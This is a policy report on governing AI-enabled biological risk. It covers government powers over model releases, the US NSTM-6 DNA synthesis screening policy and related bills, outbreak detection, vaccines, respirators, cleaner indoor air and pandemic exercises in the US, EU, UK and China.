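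The task force is also building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of defeating a model's safeguards) and other problems. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". An unexpected gain in biological ability doesn't clearly count as one of these problems, so a developer could argue in good faith that nothing had gone wrong. If officials want companies to report such gains, they should explicitly list them as reportable and set a deadline.

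### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In the accord, "super intelligence" means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

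The companies have since accepted deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each is to have a safety monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

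Panjabi notes that the accord covers biosecurity among other risks, but that companies still largely choose their own safeguards and decide when a danger is serious enough to act on. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own threshold for biological risk, but not whether that threshold was right. The accord could delay a dangerous release only if the company chose to wait. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign it.

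### Which American powers could stop a release

The Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Congress had passed no law creating broad authority to regulate AI. The July policy on biological research restricts laboratory work to create certain dangerous agents, including agents designed on a computer. It generally does not restrict purely computational research, including the development of new models, unless an entity from a country of concern is involved.

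The Commerce Department's export controls are the strongest tool officials have used so far. They already restrict exports that would support biological weapons, so officials could probably justify, on biological grounds, a directive like the one against Fable. But such a directive could stop a release completely only if the developer couldn't separate its foreign users from American ones, as happened in June.

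Officials can also ask a company to limit access to a model. In the spring of 2026, before any order on AI testing, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. A private request takes only hours and needs no new law, which would be valuable if a biological danger appeared suddenly. But a company can refuse, and the public may never learn what evidence officials had.

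Three proposals in Congress would replace these improvised methods. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
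- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow.

If Congress passed any of these bills, the regulator could presumably block a model because of its biological abilities. The MONITOR Act would give the regulator the clearest chance to act in time, because the developer would have to wait for an answer. Evaluators inside a company might notice a jump even earlier, during training. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by well under a year, so any dangerous ability that closed models had when the bill passed could be freely available before the evaluators arrived.

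### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the most explicit legal powers of any government discussed here. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply lists biological weapons among the risks they should assess.

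Companies don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU. It could use these powers over biological risks, though probably only after release, and people could be harmed while it gathers evidence.

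The Act's rules for general-purpose models probably don't reach most biological design tools, because a model that only handles DNA or proteins is not general-purpose. A narrow tool could also create a serious danger while staying below the computing threshold. The American system has the same weakness, since officials there have concentrated on frontier models.

Britain has excellent testers but little formal power over releases. The government created UK AISI without legal authority to demand a model or block its launch. If the institute found that a model had a dangerous biological capability, ministers could ask the developer to delay the release, share the evidence with Washington or warn British health agencies. Warning the agencies may be the most dependable option because it needs no cooperation from a foreign company or government.

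China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many AI services before offering them to the public, so officials can delay a launch within China. The rules, which took effect in 2023, deal mainly with the content these services produce, and they don't apply to models that companies develop but don't offer to the Chinese public. They don't ensure that anyone has tested a model's biological abilities before its weights go online.

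China's commerce ministry proposed a further control in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover 23 AI technologies and the deployment of restricted models overseas. One of its stated aims is to prevent misuse. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Chinese officials might therefore be able to stop a dangerous open-weight model before its release, but the draft would not cover models already released.

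### After the weights are public

American export controls generally exempt published technology. The European Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but the order would not remove copies from private computers.

Officials could still make the model harder to use by asking websites to stop offering it and cloud companies to stop running it. That would inconvenience casual users and people without powerful computers. Officials could also press the developer not to publish a stronger version. These steps would barely hinder a determined group with its own hardware.

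The remaining options don't depend on controlling the model. Officials can tell DNA suppliers what to look for, warn hospitals and laboratories, and give defenders early access to stronger closed models. Police can still investigate people who try to make a biological weapon, because that is illegal whatever software they used. Agencies can take these steps much faster if they agreed on them before the release and the people who carry them out are still in their jobs.

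## DNA screening, disease detection and protection of the public

Once anyone can download a dangerous model, governments have to rely on defences that work no matter which model an attacker used. A supplier can refuse to make a dangerous piece of DNA without knowing what software designed it, and a respirator filters the air whether a virus came from a laboratory or an animal. Some of these defences exist today, and others would take years to build.

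### How a supplier screens an order

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. Some laboratories instead have a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on the spot. DNA synthesis screening adds checks before anyone makes the DNA:

1. A customer sends the supplier a sequence and says who they are.
2. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
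3. The supplier checks that the customer is genuine. If the software has flagged the order, staff also ask whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it.
4. If doubts remain, the supplier turns the order down and reports it to the authorities.

Most flagged orders are probably innocent, because people who want part of a pathogen's genome are usually studying the disease it causes. Checking the customer therefore matters as much as the screening software. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), recommends that everyone involved in transferring sequences of concern keep records. After an outbreak, those records could help investigators find out who bought which sequences.

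In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call synthesis the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. It is also one of the few places where a government can check the output of an open-weight design tool. But the United States has been slow to use it. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the buyer properly. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it published a framework that tied screening to federal research grants, but suppliers mostly certified themselves.

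### The US policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will publish a list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, send orders through approved screening software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

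The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decides which software to approve. It will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test the software and the suppliers, partly by posing as an adversary. This oversight is the main improvement on self-certification. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on coverage in the journal *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified checks as real progress.

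Without controls on its use, a benchtop machine could make DNA from a sequence that no supplier has seen. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but not each use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that under the new policy a machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The rule covers only new machines. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones.

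Approved screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. If two suppliers each receive one slightly odd request, neither may see a reason to worry, but an agency that receives both reports might.

A grant recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally. Kevin Esvelt, who supports the policy, expects it to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety staff.

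The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027. President Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025 and gave officials 90 days, but they took 18 months. Full enforcement will come about 29 months after his order, even though the basic technology already existed and companies have screened DNA orders since the 2000s. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a government that waited for a jump in biological capability before starting such a policy would almost certainly finish too late.

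### Who is outside the policy

NSTM-6 binds only people and organisations that receive federal life-science funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. This gap is more serious than the percentage suggests, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant.

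The policy can still hinder such a person indirectly, because a supplier that must screen its university customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. But NTI points out that nothing requires this, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Such a supplier can charge less and deliver faster than competitors that screen.

The policy also does not cover developers of biological design tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy puts the responsibility on suppliers and their customers. NIST has warned that current screening tools could miss some sequences designed by AI, so screening software will have to improve as design tools do.

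NIST may not have enough money for this work. The policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy noted that NIST has a lot to do in very little time. In July 2026 the House passed H.R. 3029, a bill that would have NIST develop voluntary screening standards. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists $5 million a year for the work from 2027 to 2031. The Senate has received the bill but not passed it.

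Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) call NSTM-6 a big step towards those goals. They add that many screening systems need updating because of recent technical advances, including AI agents, and that screening could one day become less reliable than they had hoped. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Hiring a few people to do that would be one of the cheapest improvements.

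### Proposed laws in the United States

Congress could extend screening to every customer. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). The bill would cover any company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, wherever the company is based. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years.

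Inspectors would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against a person and $750,000 against an organisation. To limit the burden on honest researchers, the bill would let suppliers offer faster reviews to universities with a good record and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. It would also require the department to have a fast way to add new sequences to the list provisionally. This would be especially useful after a jump in AI capability, because suppliers could act on a warning before officials had finished studying it.

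Many of the companies the law would regulate support it. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the law's backers. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Strong screening benefits AI companies by reducing the pressure on them to restrict their models. DNA companies that already screen would also benefit if their competitors had to pay for it. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a badly written law could protect large suppliers from competition, because they can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

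A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House on August 31. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows it still in committee. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants Congress to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the new session. If Congress did so in March 2027 and the Commerce Department took its full year to write the rules, they would be ready in March 2028.

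### Screening in Europe and the rest of the world

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen. Britain issued detailed guidance in October 2024 but left compliance voluntary.

| Measure | Who must comply | Position in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | In full force from October 2027 | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |
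| US bill, S. 3741 | Companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to US customers | In committee | $750,000 for an organisation |
| EU Biotech Act | Companies making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 | 5% of yearly worldwide revenue |
| UK guidance | Nobody | Published in 2024 | None |

For a single penalty, the European maximum would be higher than the American one for any company with yearly revenue above $15 million.

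Britain's weaker rules may matter less than they seem to, because a supplier that wants American customers has to follow American rules. Buyers in the United States account for roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But a British supplier with no American customers could still decide not to screen.

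*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. This probably understates how many orders are screened, because the largest suppliers, including China's BGI, generally screen, and others may do so without advertising it. Many countries have no screening rules. The paper recommends starting with basic checks and cheap software in those countries, because demanding the most advanced methods might discourage small suppliers from screening at all.

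### The July 2026 policy on risky research

The White House released a separate policy in July 2026 on high-risk research, mainly "dangerous gain of function" research, which could make a pathogen more harmful. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, on the policy's three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical field must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders must be accountable for evaluating and reporting them.

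The policy protects a great deal of useful research by leaving most purely computational work alone, and most of that research never leads to a physical pathogen. But the policy can't stop anyone from downloading a published design tool. DNA suppliers could provide a useful second check on people who use such tools by screening every customer, but no American rule yet requires them to.

American law gives the policy only limited support. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Federal Select Agent Program is the only federal system for laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties. The program covers a list of pathogens and toxins, which might not include a new agent.

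### Finding an outbreak

If prevention fails, someone has to detect the outbreak. In October 2001 a doctor in Florida examined a critically ill newspaper employee and suspected anthrax, a disease most American doctors never see. Laboratories confirmed the diagnosis within two days, making it the first recognised case in the anthrax letter attacks. A single patient can be enough to alert doctors when the disease is that rare, but an illness that looks like influenza might infect thousands of people before any doctor thought it unusual.

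Health agencies look for patterns across many patients. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects data from most US emergency rooms, usually within a day of each visit, and looks for unexpected rises in particular symptoms. Wastewater can provide an earlier sign because infected people often shed a virus before they see a doctor, and some never see one. A single sample can cover a whole city without anyone taking a test.

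| Method | What it looks for | When it can raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and laboratories | Severe or unusual illness | After the first patients seek care |
| Emergency-room data | More patients than usual with the same symptoms | About a day after the visits, if there are enough to stand out |
| Wastewater tests | Viruses on a chosen list | Often several days before most patients seek care |
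| Broad genetic sequencing | Any virus or bacterium | Possibly before anyone is ill, if enough people are infected |

Routine wastewater tests in London found poliovirus over several months in 2022, and health officials offered young children in the city an extra vaccine dose before anyone was known to be paralysed. In New York State that summer, nobody was testing wastewater for polio, and officials learned that the virus was spreading only after it paralysed a young man. They then tested stored wastewater and found the virus in a sample from April, about three months before they announced his case.

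Metagenomic sequencing could avoid that problem. A laboratory reads millions or billions of fragments of whatever genetic material is in a sample, rather than testing for one virus, and software looks for anything dangerous, unfamiliar or increasing quickly. This might be the only way to catch a "stealth" pandemic early.

The virus is hard to detect because very few of the fragments come from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when 1% of a city's people are infected, one fragment in ten million comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will then find about 100 of them. When only 0.01% of people are infected, it will find about one, which is too few to be sure the virus is present.

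Catching an outbreak at half the size takes about twice as much sequencing. If infections double every week, each extra week of warning therefore roughly doubles the number of fragments a laboratory has to read. The second or third extra week might be well worth the money, but adding a tenth would bring the total cost to about a thousand times the starting level.

For any method, the time gained depends on how many people are infected when it raises the alarm:

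$$\text{days gained} = d \times \log_2\frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

Here *d* is the doubling time in days, $n_1$ is the number of infections when the old method detects the outbreak, and $n_2$ is the number when the new one does. Detecting an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 10,000 gains about 23 days if infections double weekly, but only about 10 days if they double every three days.

Testing travellers can also gain time. The CDC's airport programme asks arriving passengers to volunteer nasal swabs and sequences the viruses it finds. In the winter of 2021–22 it detected two new versions of the omicron variant, one 7 days and the other 43 days before anyone else reported them in the United States. The difference suggests that luck plays a part, since an infected traveller has to arrive at a participating airport and agree to the swab.

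British hospitals use broad sequencing to treat patients as well as to watch for outbreaks. In a programme that began at St Thomas' Hospital in London, laboratories sequence samples from people with severe lung infections and can identify the cause within about six hours. In late 2024 the government announced plans to expand the programme from 10 hospital sites to 30. This seems a particularly good investment because the results can help doctors choose better treatments even when there is no outbreak, so the equipment and staff would already be in use when a new disease appeared.

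### Vaccines and treatments

A stockpile is the fastest medical defence against a pathogen that officials expected. The US government says it has enough smallpox vaccine for every American, so vaccination could begin within days. For an unfamiliar virus, doctors would probably wait most of a year for a vaccine, as they did for COVID-19, unless governments come close to the 100-day goal.

The US health department has made uneven progress towards faster vaccines. In August 2025 it announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines, such as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, can be developed quickly, but officials argued that they did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. Three months earlier, the department had put $500 million into vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses, which officials hoped would each protect against many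 related strains. If they do, some people could be protected before an outbreak begins. But this approach would help less against a virus from an unexpected family, for which the speed of mRNA matters most.

Britain has secured its own mRNA manufacturing capacity. Moderna opened a factory at Harwell, near Oxford, in 2025 that can make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. At that rate, the 138 million doses needed to give 69 million people two each would take about 29 weeks to make. Hospital staff and the people at highest risk could get the first doses long before then. Designing and testing the vaccine would take additional time.

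New drugs can take even longer. US regulators authorised Paxlovid, Pfizer's pill for COVID-19, almost two years after scientists published the virus's genome. But existing drugs can help much sooner. Britain's RECOVERY trial began enrolling patients in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors everywhere could use it immediately. The trial was fast partly because Britain already had research staff in hospitals across the country. Governments could keep such a network ready at modest cost by having it run ordinary trials between emergencies.

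### Masks, respirators and cleaner air

At the start of 2020, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out at least 95% of very small particles. The health department estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in one year of a severe pandemic, a rate that would have used up the stockpile in about 30 hours.

Manufacturers could not fill the gap quickly. By March 2020, 3M, one of the largest makers, had doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million respirators a month. The health department's estimate implied that the United States alone would need almost three times as many.

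Reusable respirators would avoid much of this problem. They have a rubber or silicone face piece and replaceable filters, and one can last a worker through an entire pandemic. Esvelt estimates that essential workers make up about 10% of Americans, which would be about 34 million people. At an assumed price of $30 each, respirators for all of them would cost about $1 billion. If they lasted ten years in storage, that would be $100 million a year, plus the cost of filters, storage and fitting. Officials could distribute them before an outbreak, so workers would have almost no wait in an emergency. Few other defences offer so much protection for the money, but respirators work only if people wear them properly.

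Cleaner indoor air protects people who forget their masks or refuse to wear them. In 2023 the CDC recommended at least five changes of clean air an hour in occupied rooms. If an infected person keeps breathing out virus at a steady rate, the amount in the air of a well-mixed room settles at

$$C = \frac{E}{V \times k}$$

where *E* is the amount released per hour, *V* is the volume of the room and *k* is the number of air changes per hour. Raising *k* from one to five therefore cuts the concentration by 80%, if nothing else removes the virus. Infections would fall by less than that, because people also infect each other at close range, where ventilation has little time to work, and at home.

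Filtering the air can bring a room up to the target without a new ventilation system. A classroom of 200 cubic metres needs 1,000 cubic metres of clean air an hour, which two fairly powerful portable filters could supply. If each pair cost $500, equipping three million classrooms would cost $1.5 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters. A government that bought the filters in advance could install them in a few weeks. Rebuilding ventilation systems would take years, but it could begin with new buildings and planned renovations. Either approach would also give the rooms cleaner air during ordinary influenza seasons.

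### Deterrence by resilience

Good defences may also discourage attacks by reducing what an adversary gains and raising its risk of punishment, as the Belfer Center argues in *Deterrence by Resilience*.

Suppose an attack is worth *G* to an adversary, that defences remove a share *r* of that gain, and that the adversary expects to be caught with probability *a* and to suffer a loss of *L* if it is. It has a reason to attack only if

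$$(1-r)\,G > a\,L$$

With invented values of 10 for the attacker's gain (*G*), 20 for the loss if punished (*L*) and 30% for the chance of being identified (*a*), an undefended target is worth attacking because the gain exceeds the expected loss of 6. If defences prevent half the harm, the gain falls to 5 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. Better forensic work could have the same effect by raising *a*. If a group doesn't care about punishment, *L* is zero and no realistic defence would deter it, though resilience would still save lives.

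Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that a country should not advertise weak biological defences also fits this formula, because deterrence depends on what the adversary thinks *r* is. If a government claims that its defences are strong and an exercise or a natural outbreak shows otherwise, the claim may do more harm than saying nothing.

The centre's proposed reserve of companies faces a more practical difficulty, because a vaccine factory that waits for an emergency may not be ready when one comes. The reserve is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, whose airlines promise aircraft for emergencies in return for preference for the government's peacetime business. The military has activated the fleet three times, most recently during the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. The airlines' crews and aircraft are ready because they fly every day.

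The United States has tried paying for emergency vaccine capacity before. In 2012 the health department gave Emergent BioSolutions a contract to keep a Baltimore factory ready for a pandemic. In 2021 workers there contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had been destroyed or would have to be because of quality problems at the company. The Belfer Center's reserve would probably work better if its members made other medicines as their regular business and the government regularly tested how fast they could switch production.

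The wider idea has support in the AI industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic published a two-part policy proposal in June 2026 on what developers should have to do and how society can prepare for threats that AI may accelerate. Anthropic would benefit if governments paid for more of the protection, but its own controls can't protect anyone from a competitor's open-weight model.

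### The British and American programmes

Britain has the clearer overall plan. Its 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make the country resilient by 2030 to all biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The strategy put existing government spending on biosecurity at about £1.5 billion a year, or roughly £22 per person. In June 2025 the government announced another £1 billion for a new national biosecurity centre at Weybridge, where scientists study animal diseases, some of which can infect people.

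The American government can do far more when it decides to act, because it funds much of the world's biomedical research and its purchasing rules affect DNA suppliers on other continents. But its plans have changed with each administration, and the cuts to White House biosecurity staff made them harder to carry out. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines and tests, and better protective equipment, but Congress never approved the full programme.

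Britain could make DNA screening a condition of public research grants, as the United States is doing, and would probably not need a new law to do so. The United States could adopt a single long-term strategy with a named official responsible for it, as Britain has, so that a change of president would be less likely to interrupt the work.

### Rehearsing the response

Officials can find some of the weaknesses in a plan by acting it out. In March 2021, NTI and the Munich Security Conference brought together 19 senior leaders and experts from four continents for an exercise about an imaginary pandemic. An unusual virus appeared in a fictional country, and the participants later learned that terrorists had released it. Eighteen months into the scenario, the virus had killed about 270 million people.

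Some of the fictional governments responded to the first warning with mass testing and limits on gatherings, while others tried to keep their economies open. The first group suffered far fewer deaths, but the organisers wrote that outcome into the scenario, so it doesn't prove that early action works. In the discussion, participants found that many governments would hesitate because they had not decided what evidence would justify costly measures. They recommended that each country agree on triggers in advance, and they wanted governments to act on early signs even though some alarms would be false.

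Britain held its largest pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. It involved every government department and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The official inquiry into COVID-19 had recommended a national exercise at least every three years.

An exercise helps only if somebody fixes the problems it finds. In 2016 Exercise Cygnus showed that Britain was not prepared for a severe influenza pandemic, and it produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, three months into the first COVID-19 lockdown, the government had completed eight.
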